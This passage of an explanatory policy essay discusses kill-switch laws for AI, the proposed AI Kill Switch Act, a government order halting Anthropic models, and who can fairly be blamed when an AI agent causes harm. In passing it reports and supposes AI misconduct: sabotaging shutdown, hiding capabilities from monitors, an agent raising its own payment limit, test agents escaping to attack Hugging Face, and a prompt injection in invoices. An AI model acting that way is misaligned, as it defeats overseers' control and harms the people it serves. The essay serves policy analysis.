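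The wholesaler could also take on the provider's obligations if it bought the invoice-only agent and then used it to rank job applicants. Under Article 25, those obligations can apply to a company that changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. The wholesaler would then have to design the oversight as well as staff it.

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* reports that, under the Commission's draft, adding a human reviewer doesn't help a provider get an exemption from the high-risk class if the reviewer can't in fact overturn the system's output.

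The draft guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. Their broad reading is sensible for agents, because a vendor can't know in advance everything customers will ask an agent to do. But it gives vendors a reason to exclude uses in their paperwork that the product still allows, so regulators will have to compare those exclusions with the uses the vendor promotes.

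*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists transparency rules that still apply to agents outside the high-risk class, such as telling people they are dealing with an AI and marking synthetic content. These rules would let the wholesaler's suppliers know that an agent had emailed them, but would not give anyone a way to stop the agent.

### California's attempt and the duties already in force

California came close to passing a kill-switch law in 2024. Its legislature approved SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that applied mainly to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to build in the ability to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training, the model itself, and any modified versions under the developer's control. The duty would not have covered copies that other people had downloaded, since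 the developer could not stop them.

SB 1047 would also have required each developer to describe the conditions under which it would carry out a full shutdown. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, regardless of whether anyone used them in risky settings, and could give the public a false sense of security. The EU's approach starts from the setting instead, so it can leave out a powerful agent that does ordinary office work.

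California's later law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it omits SB 1047's full-shutdown duty. Some narrower shutdown duties already apply elsewhere. For example, the EU's kill-functionality rule for algorithmic trading covers an investment firm whose AI agent sets the details of its orders.

Congress may also limit what states can do. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, a separate bipartisan bill that would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. Under a November summary from one of its sponsors, states could instead keep stricter laws. Lieu has said he would reject a bill that barred states from exceeding the federal standard.

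### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

H.R. 9917, which Lieu and Moran introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, targets very large developers, as SB 1047 did. Unlike SB 1047, it would give the federal government power to order a stop.

The bill covers a company that meets two financial tests. The company must operate an AI system whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It must also offer that technology to others, for example as a hosted service, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates' revenue. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, $100 million buys 50 million chip-hours, enough to run 20,000 chips for about three and a half months.

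The wholesaler is far below both limits, so any duty would fall on the company behind the model its agent uses. The bill would also not cover a well-funded laboratory with a powerful model but no revenue, though the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to update the definitions of covered companies and technology within 90 days and every year after.

The Secretary would also have to write rules requiring these companies to keep four technical capabilities:

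- stopping inference, so that the model produces no more output
- ending users' access to the technology
- suspending a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk
- shutting the technology down.

The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026) also lists throttling as a requirement. Under the bill itself, the Secretary must consider throttling and other graduated measures when writing the rules, such as disabling one capability or moving dependent work to a backup system, but need not adopt them. The Secretary must also consider the danger of disrupting critical infrastructure. The government would publish voluntary shutdown standards within 180 days, which could be three months after the binding rules are due.

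### When the government could order a stop

The Secretary could issue an order after determining, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that a "covered incident" had occurred.

| Covered incident | Must anyone suffer harm first? |
|---|---|
| The AI sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down | No |
| The AI does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage | Yes |
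| The AI hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | No |
| The AI pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend (a "loss-of-control scenario") | No |

Three of the four categories let the government act before anyone gets hurt, but they may also cover trivial events. The bill's examples of lost control include an AI that alters "operational rules or safety restrictions" without permission. If the wholesaler's agent raised its own payment limit from $10,000 to $11,000, the developer might have to report that to the government. But the developer would probably not have to report an agent that lost $189,000 by paying false invoices, because it was pursuing the goal its user gave it. The Secretary's yearly update doesn't cover the definition of an incident, so Congress should set a minimum severity itself.

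A company would have to report an incident within 15 days of learning of it. If the Secretary ordered a stop, the company would have to comply as soon as practicable. It would also have to preserve the model's weights and records of its activity, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. The Secretary would then have to verify that the company had complied, through an audit, an inspection or another forensic review, and report to Congress on the incident and the order.

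The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the petition would fail. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., within 60 days of the order. Keeping the order in force during a challenge makes sense in an emergency. Letting the Secretary reject a petition without answering seems harder to justify, because a company that must shut down its main product deserves at least a short written answer.

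Ordinary violations could bring penalties of up to $2 million a day, and violations of the emergency provisions up to $20 million a day, after notice and a chance for a hearing. At the higher rate, a company with $500 million in revenue from the technology could owe that much after 25 days. A company with $50 billion in such revenue would take almost seven years to owe the full amount, although by then the Attorney General could have asked a court to enforce the order.

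The bill's weakest provision gives a company 30 days after discovering a technical defect to correct it, and if the company does so, a violation caused by the defect doesn't count. This is reasonable for a fault found in a drill, but the bill itself requires no routine drills, and it requires an audit only after a company confirms that it has obeyed an order. A company could therefore discover during an emergency that its switch doesn't work, and still escape a penalty for the defect by fixing it within 30 days.

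### An incident that began in a test

Lieu's office wrote that the bill "addresses the problems caused by these two recent incidents", meaning OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face and the dispute over Anthropic's models. The bill's text makes it doubtful that it addresses the problems caused by either incident.

A covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The exclusion has a good purpose, because testers often try to provoke an AI into sabotage or concealment, and developers would have a reason to test less if every successful attempt counted as a covered incident. But Broadband Breakfast pointed out that the Hugging Face breach began inside an OpenAI hacking test.

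OpenAI could argue that the agents were still taking the test when they attacked Hugging Face, so the exclusion applied throughout. The government could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a "controlled environment", and that agents that have broken into another company's servers are no longer in one. That argument is persuasive for red-teaming but less so for "other structured testing", which the bill leaves undefined.

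OpenAI had also not released the model involved, and Broadband Breakfast reads the bill as covering only systems that a company offers to others. A court could adopt that reading or a broader one, because the definition of covered technology depends only on the cost of computing power, and OpenAI would surely qualify as a covered company through its other models. But the clause on covered companies refers to making "such technology" available, which favours the narrower reading.

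These definitions affect whether the government would learn of an incident in time. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff traced suspicious scanning to agents in the test. If that had counted as a covered incident, a report would have been due by 12 July, when the break-in was already under way. If the unauthorised internet access that another team saw in late May had counted, the deadline would have fallen in mid-June, early enough for an order to prevent the attack. With the exclusion, OpenAI could have argued that it didn't have to report either event.

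An order issued after OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on 20 July would have come too late for Hugging Face. It might still have helped, because OpenAI did not find one version of the models until 29 July, and a government audit might have found it sooner. Congress could remove much of the uncertainty by ending the exclusion as soon as a system reaches anything outside its test environment without permission. Failures that stayed inside the test environment would remain exempt, so developers could keep provoking them in tests.

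The bill fits the Anthropic dispute even less well, which concerned a way for users to get round a model's safeguards. None of the bill's four categories clearly covers such a weakness before it causes serious damage. The bill also does not change export control law, so the Commerce Department could issue the same kind of order again.

### What happens to the bill in January

The bill was still in committee at the end of November and will lapse if it doesn't become law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Lieu and Moran would then have to start over by reintroducing it.

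The bill's prospects may improve even if it lapses. House Democrats elected Lieu chair of their caucus on 18 November, the party's fourth-highest post in the House, and from January he will help set the agenda of a House his party controls. If he has to reintroduce the bill, he will have a chance to rewrite the testing exclusion.

### The June order against Anthropic

The June case gives some idea of what happens when a government stops an AI model without rules written for the purpose. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

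The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, 12 June. Its ban on foreign nationals included Anthropic employees who were foreign nationals. Anthropic could not cut off only those users, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours. It asked Amazon's cloud business to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to LBC. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

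The government did not publish the order, its reasons or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely authority. Under that law, the Commerce Department can tell a company privately, by letter, that it needs a licence for a particular export. It has often used these letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that the letters take effect immediately, without the usual public consultation.

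This law less clearly covers people who only use a model over the internet. Export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. The model's weights count as technology under these rules, but users never receive them. Some of the model's answers might count too, such as instructions for a cyberattack. Rozenshtein notes that in January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, because the existing rules had not traditionally covered foreign use of American online software. He still considers the legal basis plausible, and calls the case the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

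The two sides also disagreed about the danger. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed some of Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the method could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the method had revealed a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. It later reported that every model it tested, including some much weaker ones, could reproduce the report's single demonstration of an attack.

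Anthropic ran those tests itself and had a strong interest in the result. But the government published no evidence contradicting them, so outsiders can't tell whether it prevented a serious danger or withdrew two models over a minor fault. Some secrecy is reasonable when publicity could teach attackers the method, but the government could still have stated what standard it was applying.

On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls altogether on 30 June, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable the next day. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported method in more than 99% of cases but also wrongly flagged more harmless coding requests. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) said it was unclear what had changed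 to satisfy the department, particularly about access by foreign nationals. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter that ended the dispute as saying that a licence is "no longer required".

An order under the AI Kill Switch Act would differ in several ways.

| | The June order | An order under the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Commerce Department | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting two other officials |
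| What justifies it | No published standard | One of four kinds of incident |
| How far it reaches | Every foreign national, and in practice every user | Action "proportionate" to the incident |
| Who learns the reasons | Neither the public nor, in any detail, Anthropic | Congress, through a report |
| How the company can respond | It negotiated with the government | It can petition the Secretary and go to court |
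| When it ends | After 18 days, when the department withdrew it | The bill sets no end date or conditions for lifting it |

The June stop showed that a government can quickly halt a hosted model when the developer cooperates. But it was much too broad. Even if the government was right about Fable, the order also took Mythos away from people who were using it to defend computer systems. The bill would improve on this in most respects, but a company that fixed the problem on the tenth day would still have no set procedure for asking to resume.

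### Who should be able to order a shutdown

A developer knows its own systems best and can act fastest, which are reasons to give it the kill switch, but it also loses money and customers for every hour that a model is off. *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, argues that governments need switches too. If one developer noticed a serious problem in another's system, it could take hours or days to reach the right people and persuade them to act. A government might also need to stop several companies at once.

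The bill's supporters say a guaranteed switch would also help the industry. Mark Beall of The AI Policy Network compares it to brakes, which let cars go fast. Lieu's office cites a poll by The AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported requiring companies to keep a shutdown capability. Voters could support that requirement without wanting the Secretary of Homeland Security to decide when to use the switch.

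Klaassen and Frazier object that kill-switch proposals leave too much unclear, and the bill only partly resolves this. It names the Secretary as the person who would order a stop. It is vaguer about what a company would have to shut off, since a "proportionate" response could mean suspending one account or withdrawing a model that millions of people use. The bill lists the incidents that would justify an order, but the loss-of-control category is so wide that a Secretary who wanted to act could often find an incident that fitted.

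An official who wanted to punish a company could use a shutdown power to do it, so it matters whether people trust the official in charge. The June order came after the Pentagon had tried to blacklist Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. According to TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World's Most Powerful*, a federal judge found that the blacklisting was probably unlawful retaliation for protected speech. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar cyber abilities. This doesn't prove that the June order was a punishment.

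TechRound also raises the practical objection that a dangerous capability may already have spread beyond the developer's control, and that without technical means behind it, a legal kill switch is "a declaration rather than a control". This is a good argument against relying on orders to developers once a model's weights are public. It has less force against the bill, which would require companies to keep those technical means for the models they host. Other critics worry that attackers could take over the switch, a danger that grows with the number of systems one switch controls.

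Even on the day of the order, Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued days earlier for such a power, with third-party assessments and protection against political favouritism. Rozenshtein likewise wants Congress to set standards and a defined process if the government is going to switch models on and off.

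The hardest disagreement is therefore about how much proof the government should need before it acts. Waiting for a judge could let an attack continue, while letting an official act alone risks an order like the one in June. Congress could let the Secretary order a stop immediately but have the order lapse after a week unless a judge agreed that a covered incident had occurred and that a narrower measure wouldn't be enough. Under that rule, the government would have had to defend an order like June's in court by the seventh day or let the models return. A week is still a long time for a hospital that depends on the model, so the Secretary would also need to find out who uses a system before ordering it shut down.

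## When a human can fairly be held accountable

Legislators can decide who must oversee an agent and who must keep a kill switch. But if the agent does harm, whether it is fair to blame one of those people depends mainly on what that person could have known and done.

### Cause, accountability, blame and liability

People use the word "responsible" for several different things, which can fall on different people after the same event.

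| Notion | What it means | After the fraudulent payment |
|---|---|---|
| Causal responsibility | Contributing to what happened | The fraudster, the agent and the clerk all contributed, as did whoever let the agent edit account numbers |
| Accountability | Having to explain and answer for an outcome, and to bear consequences for it | The clerk explains why she approved the payment, and the finance director explains why the agent had that access |
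| Blame | A judgment that someone did wrong and could have done better | It depends on what the clerk's screen showed and how much time she had |
| Legal liability | Owing compensation or facing punishment under the law | The wholesaler still owes the real supplier the money, whoever was at fault |

In the master's thesis *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, Wilkins (2019) also distinguishes accountability from responsibility in the sense of a duty set beforehand. The clerk's responsibility is to check payments, while her accountability is her readiness to explain what she did, including things nobody had listed as her job.

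The clerk can give a full account of the payment and still not be blamed for it. A company should want that to be possible, because it needs her explanation to tell who was at fault. If explaining a mistake amounts to confessing to it, she has good reason to say as little as she can.

### Why fair blame seems to need both safeguards

The case for having both human review and a kill switch can be set out as an argument:

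1. It is fair to blame a person for what an agent did only if she could have known about the harmful act and could have prevented it.
2. Automation bias undermines her ability to know.
3. The lack of a working stop undermines her ability to prevent.
4. So a company that wants to hold its staff fairly to blame needs both effective review and a working kill switch.

The opening premise is plausible, but "could have" must include what a person could have done earlier. A drunk driver who can't brake in time is still to blame because he could have stayed out of the car. Similarly, a clerk who muted the agent's warnings last week can't excuse herself today by saying she saw none. Her blame depends on what she would have known and been able to do if she had done her job reasonably well up to that point. The premise also applies only to blame, since the wholesaler's debt to its supplier doesn't depend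 on what anyone knew.

The claim about automation bias is only partly true, because the bias makes knowing harder but not impossible. Some of Anthropic's testers rejected the dangerous command. But 86% approved it, and one can infer little about a person from a mistake that most people make under the same conditions.

Suppose half of all clerks are careful and half are careless, and the careless ones miss every bad payment. If the task is so badly designed that careful clerks miss 86% of bad payments too, a miss lowers the chance that a clerk is careful only from 50% to 46%. If a better screen cuts careful clerks' miss rate to 10%, a miss lowers that chance to 9%. So a company that improves its review process is also more justified in drawing conclusions about a clerk from a miss.

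A common fault can still deserve blame. Most drivers speed at some point, and the police can fairly fine them because they can slow down simply by deciding to. Automation bias seems harder to control, since Skitka's students did no better when the experimenters ordered them to check. The clerk has more control over things that make the bias worse, such as taking a phone call while she approves payments, so it is fairer to blame her for those.

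The premise about the kill switch is the weakest. When a payment waits for the clerk's approval, she can prevent it without a kill switch by clicking "reject". The switch matters when the agent acts without asking or when the harm continues after a bad approval. Even then, a working switch gives the technician control only if she has the authority and enough time to use it.

The conclusion is therefore a little too strong. For a payment that needs approval, a fair chance to spot the problem is enough. For work that nobody approves, someone needs an alarm and a usable way to stop the agent. The wholesaler needs both safeguards because its agent does both kinds of work, but a kill switch can't make it fair to blame the clerk for a fraud that her screen didn't show.

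### The responsibility gap and meaningful human control

The argument implies that nobody is to blame if nobody could have known about or prevented what a machine did. The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this the "responsibility gap" in 2004. He was writing about machines that learn, whose behaviour their makers and operators can't fully predict. Bahidika argues that agents widen the gap, because the user didn't authorise the particular act, the developer didn't foresee the setting, and the agent itself can't bear responsibility.

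Paying the wrong person is a foreseeable failure for an AI agent that handles money. A wholesaler that uses an agent to pay invoices can't predict which invoice will fool it, but can predict that some invoice will. The wholesaler can estimate how often this will happen, limit how much the agent may pay, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Whoever makes those decisions, or neglects to make them, can fairly be held accountable for them. The accountability gap is therefore narrower than it looks, but it remains for failures that nobody could reasonably have expected, even as a type.

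Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven approached the problem from the other side and asked what people need in order to keep "meaningful human control" over a machine. They developed their account mainly with autonomous weapons in mind. It has two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system's behaviour responds to the moral reasons that matter to the people concerned, and to the relevant facts.
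- **Tracing:** the outcome can be traced to at least one person involved in designing or using the system who understands what it can do and accepts moral responsibility for it.

Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. A rule that holds every payment to a newly changed account helps the system track the company's reason for caution, which is to avoid paying strangers. If the manager who wrote the rule understands its limits, she can satisfy the tracing condition.

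A clerk who approves everything satisfies neither condition, even though her name is on every payment. Her approvals don't make the agent respond to reasons, and she may know little about what it did before it asked her. The conditions are a helpful test of a company's paperwork, but they don't specify exactly how well a person must understand a system or who should pay for the damage when something goes wrong.

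### When the nearest person takes the blame

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) applies the term to human operators who are blamed when an automated system fails, even though they had little control over it. Blaming the operator protects the system's reputation.

Her main historical example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve had jammed open and was letting cooling water drain away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the operators shut off the emergency pumps because they thought there was too much water. Newspapers blamed human error. The operators did make the accident worse, but they acted on misleading readings, and the plant's managers had known for weeks about the clogged filters that started the trouble.

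Aviation law contains a similar mismatch. A US rule makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, even though software does much of the flying. According to Elish, regulators can certify an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so the pilot is the only part of the system that can officially fail.

The operator isn't always blamed for an accident. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and newspapers blamed the computer. The technicians couldn't see the malfunction, and by the time the public heard of it, investigators had spent months finding the cause. Elish concludes that operators are most at risk of being blamed right after a highly publicised accident, before anyone has studied the system.

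A company that uses agents should expect the same pattern. After the fraud, it can easily find that the clerk clicked "approve", but it will take longer to find out that the agent had changed the account number before asking her.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the system and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

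| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looked down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | The system detected Herzberg but classified her as a vehicle |
| 3.9 | The car came out of a curve, and an attentive driver could have seen her |
| 1.2 | The system determined that a crash was imminent, and held off braking for a second so that the operator could act |
| About 1 | The operator looked up |
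| 0.02 | She began to steer |

The system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict her path. Its designers had not accounted for people crossing the road outside a crosswalk. They had also ruled out emergency braking when it could only soften a crash, not prevent it.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. Her phone had been streaming a television show for the whole trip, and she looked down for nearly a third of it. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to begin a response that prevented the crash.

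It also listed failures by Uber as contributing factors. The company had removed the second operator from each car and rarely reviewed the videos it recorded of the remaining one. It had switched off the automatic braking that Volvo built into the car, because the radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Uber's test division had no dedicated safety manager.

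The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organisation that had not put safety first (Insurance Journal, *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car*, 2019). The human factors commentary site Visual Expert found it surprising that the board still called the operator's conduct the probable cause and Uber's only contributory, even though it accepted that people are very bad at monitoring automation. These labels matter less than they seem to, because the NTSB investigates causes and does not assign fault or legal liability.

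Prosecutors charged only the operator for the crash that killed Herzberg. Within days of the crash, Tempe's police chief said Uber was probably not at fault. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company, which had settled with Herzberg's family. In 2020 a grand jury indicted the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

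In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin argues that Vasquez was a moral crumple zone and attributes her streaming to the way the brain responds to monitoring a reliable machine. That explanation fits only partly. Vasquez set up the phone at the start of the trip, before she could have become bored on that drive, and company rules forbade using it. She also had a working brake and enough time to use it, so under the two-condition test it was fair to assign her some blame.

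But Uber meets the same test for accountability more easily than Vasquez, its safety operator. She had a few seconds to prevent the death, while the company had months. Its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, its operators had reported people crossing away from crosswalks, and its training covered such crossings. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times herself, enough for complacency to become a habit, which a supervisor could have seen on video. The unfairness lies mostly in how the criminal law treated everyone else. A clerk who carefully reads three hundred requests and misses one has a much better excuse than Vasquez did.

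### Whether holding people accountable makes them careful

Assigning blame might be worthwhile even when it is slightly unfair, if expecting it made people check. In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested the effect of accountability using the same kind of simulated flight as in their earlier study. They told some students that they would have to explain and justify their performance afterwards, with different groups accountable for different aspects of it.

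| What students had to answer for | Result |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The comparison group |
| Overall performance | Fewer errors of omission and commission |
| Accuracy of their decisions | Fewer errors of omission and commission |
| Speed of response | No comparable benefit |
| Keeping the marker on its target | No comparable benefit |

Accountability therefore helped only when it covered accuracy, either alone or as part of overall performance. If the wholesaler's clerk has to explain late payments but not wrong ones, the company is holding her accountable for timeliness when it should hold her accountable for accuracy.

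A smaller experiment had a similar result. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students did a simulated combat search task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. The less reliable aid led to more errors only among students who did not have to account for their performance.

In *Automation Bias*, however, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that telling professional pilots they were accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. An inner sense of accountability may work where an instruction doesn't, or conscientious pilots may simply tend both to feel accountable and to check their instruments. Either way, a company can't assume that telling experienced staff they are accountable will work as it did with the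 students.

It is also doubtful whether the effect would last through hundreds of approvals a day. Wilkins points out that the experiments were short, that nobody knows how long the effect lasts, and that an authority figure was usually present. To see whether that presence mattered, he had 40 people play a computer game with an automated partner and no experimenter in charge. Half expected an interview afterwards. The two groups shared different amounts with the partner and scored differently, but they did not differ reliably in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions, which was his measure of accountability. He calls the result suggestive rather than conclusive.

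Lack of time is a more basic obstacle. If the clerk has 300 requests in a seven-hour day, she has 84 seconds for each. If a proper check means a five-minute call to the supplier, checking them all would take 25 hours, so she can't do it even if she is held accountable for the results. Tech Policy Press' *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* argues that time pressure and productivity targets, combined with a long run of helpful outputs, lead people to accept outputs routinely instead of scrutinizing them. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, warns that an interface can also act as a "moral buffer" that weakens users' sense of responsibility for what happens.

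The wholesaler could try to maintain conditions similar to those in the experiments. Wilkins cites a review finding that accountability works best when people learn of it before they decide and don't know what their audience thinks. Each morning, a manager could pick three of the previous day's approvals at random and ask the clerk to explain them. The clerk would expect to explain about fifteen payments a week without knowing in advance which ones. Nobody has shown that this works over months, and it would fail if the manager made clear that he wanted quick approvals. But it is more promising than waiting for a disaster before asking who approved the payment.

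### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, took the objection further in a 2022 article, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight and argued that they share two flaws. First, people are mostly unable to do the oversight the policies require. Second, because the policies are written as if people can do it, a government can adopt a faulty or controversial algorithm and point to the human reviewer as the reason it is safe. When the algorithm does harm, the blame shifts from the officials who bought it and the company that built it to the reviewer.

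Green proposes putting the burden on the institution instead. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision and show evidence that any human oversight it proposes works. The public could then review the justification, and the agency would need approval before going ahead.

Green's criticism would apply to the wholesaler if its directors had approved the agent only because "the clerk checks every payment". Under his approach, they would need to know how many bad payments she catches before relying on her. If she catches few, they would have to limit the agent or keep it away from payments.

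A defender of human oversight can reply that reviewers do better under some conditions than others. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, reviewers approved far fewer unsafe requests when they saw the consequences clearly. This is a good reply to anyone who wants to abolish human review. Green instead asks for evidence that review works, and results like these are the kind he has in mind.

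Institutional review may also decay in the same way. A committee that approves forty algorithms a year may come to read them as carelessly as the clerk reads invoices. The committee at least has more time and fewer cases, and it decides before the system is running. But a private company has no equivalent of Green's public approval, so its board, auditor or insurer would have to approve the system instead, and none of them represents the people an agent might harm.

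A third reply is that people on the receiving end of a decision often want a human who can listen and make an exception. That is a sound reason to keep a person involved even if she catches few errors, but it doesn't justify calling her a safeguard or blaming her for the errors she misses. Htin cites a classification of human roles by the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price, which could help courts tell a reviewer with real influence from a "warm body". One useful role is to add friction, as when a judge must record her own reasoning before seeing an algorithm's risk score.

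### Whether company liability is enough

The law often makes a company pay for harm whether or not any individual was in control. Employers generally have to pay for harm that their employees carelessly cause at work, and manufacturers can be liable for a defective product even if they took every reasonable care. On this view, the company is liable whether or not the clerk could have known about the fraud. The victim gets compensation from someone who can afford to pay it, and the company has a reason to do better.

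This is right about compensation, and it is a good reason not to let a responsibility gap leave victims unpaid. But a company that pays can still dismiss the clerk the next day, so the company still faces the question of whether it is fair to blame the clerk. Liability also works slowly. It may lead the directors to install a kill switch next year, but tonight's payments will stop only if someone or something at the company can stop them. And in this fraud the main victim is the wholesaler itself, so the law matters mainly because it determines whether the wholesaler can recover money from someone else, such as the agent's vendor.

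Htin's 2026 proposal, which appeared in the online Digest of the *Harvard Journal of Law and Technology*, tries to fit liability to what each party can do. It starts from a test named after the American judge Learned Hand. A party is negligent if it skips a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L

Suppose the wholesaler has a 5% chance each year of losing $189,000 to a false account number, an expected loss of $9,450. The clerk handles 300 requests a day, or about 75,000 in a year of 250 working days, and each call to a supplier costs $5 of her time. Calling about every payment would cost about $375,000, so it isn't negligent to skip most of those calls. Perhaps 200 account numbers change each year, and calling only about those would cost $1,000. If those calls would stop nearly all such frauds, it is negligent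 not to make them. But the clerk can make them only if her screen shows which numbers have changed, and the company decides whether it does.

Htin argues that the test breaks down when nobody can define the burden. If a hospital uses an AI because it sees patterns in scans that doctors can't see, asking the doctor to verify its output is asking for something close to impossible. A law that requires such checking makes the reviewer's failure all but certain, and she becomes a "liability sponge". Htin would replace the vague duty to oversee with three more specific duties:

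- **Deployers** must design the human's job around what people can do, with friction, usable signals of uncertainty, and training on what failures look like.
- **Developers** must show that their system is technically robust. If it causes harm that nobody can explain, courts would presume negligence unless the developer proves that it followed a recognised risk-management standard.
- **Both** must monitor the system after release, fix known faults and report serious failures.

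The presumption against developers helps victims, who rarely have the logs they would need to prove what went wrong. Htin prefers negligence to strict liability, which would make developers pay for harm even when they had taken reasonable care. Htin argues that strict liability would discourage innovation and open-source work, and that it suits fixed products better than systems that change after sale.

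The safe harbour is the weak point because a developer could escape liability with documents showing that it followed a standard, even if nobody had tested whether a customer can stop the agent. Courts would do better to ask for test results as well, such as the share of planted errors that reviewers catch or the time a full stop takes. Negligence law also leaves the injured party to bear the loss if everyone behaved reasonably. Bahidika would assign those losses to the party best placed to insure against them, usually the deployer.

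### Dividing the wholesaler's losses

Bahidika's general rule is that responsibility should follow control. In one example, a personal assistant with access to a user's bank account sends money to the wrong recipient. Bahidika holds the developer mainly responsible, for shipping a product that accepted such access without requiring approval, and to a lesser extent the user, for granting it. In another, a retailer's agent issues a mistaken refund, and Bahidika holds the retailer mainly responsible because it set the limits. The wholesaler is more like the retailer, because it chose the agent's tools and the approval threshold.

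The rule works for money, where the shares have to add up to the whole loss, but not for blame. If the vendor hid a known fault and the clerk ignored a clear warning, each can be fully to blame, and neither is less to blame because of what the other did.

How accountable the clerk is for the payment she approved depends mainly on what she saw. If the screen showed a familiar supplier and an ordinary sum, the people who designed the review should answer for the payment, and she should only have to give an honest account of what happened. If it showed that the agent had added the account number that morning from an emailed invoice, and she had time to call the supplier to check, she bears a fair share of the blame. The developer should answer for faults it knew of or should have found, such as the agent's readiness to follow instructions hidden in invoices, and for any claim that the product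 was safe to run unsupervised.

The night-time emergency involves the technician who holds the kill switch. The agent made 21 payments of $9,000 in 42 minutes, and different people should be held accountable for different parts of that period.

| What was happening | Payments | Loss | Who should answer for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody had noticed (20 minutes) | 10 | $90,000 | Whoever let the agent run at night without an automatic alarm |
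| The technician wondered whether to wake the finance director (15 minutes) | 7 | $63,000 | The company if it had given her no standing instruction to stop the agent; the technician if it had |
| She looked for the password (5 minutes) | 3 | $27,000 | Whoever should have arranged access and held a drill |
| The bank cancelled the login (2 minutes) | 1 | $9,000 | Nobody, if two minutes was the time the bank had agreed to |

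Even with a standing instruction, the technician is accountable for at most a third of the loss. Without one, she should not be held accountable for any of it, although hers would be the only name in the incident log.

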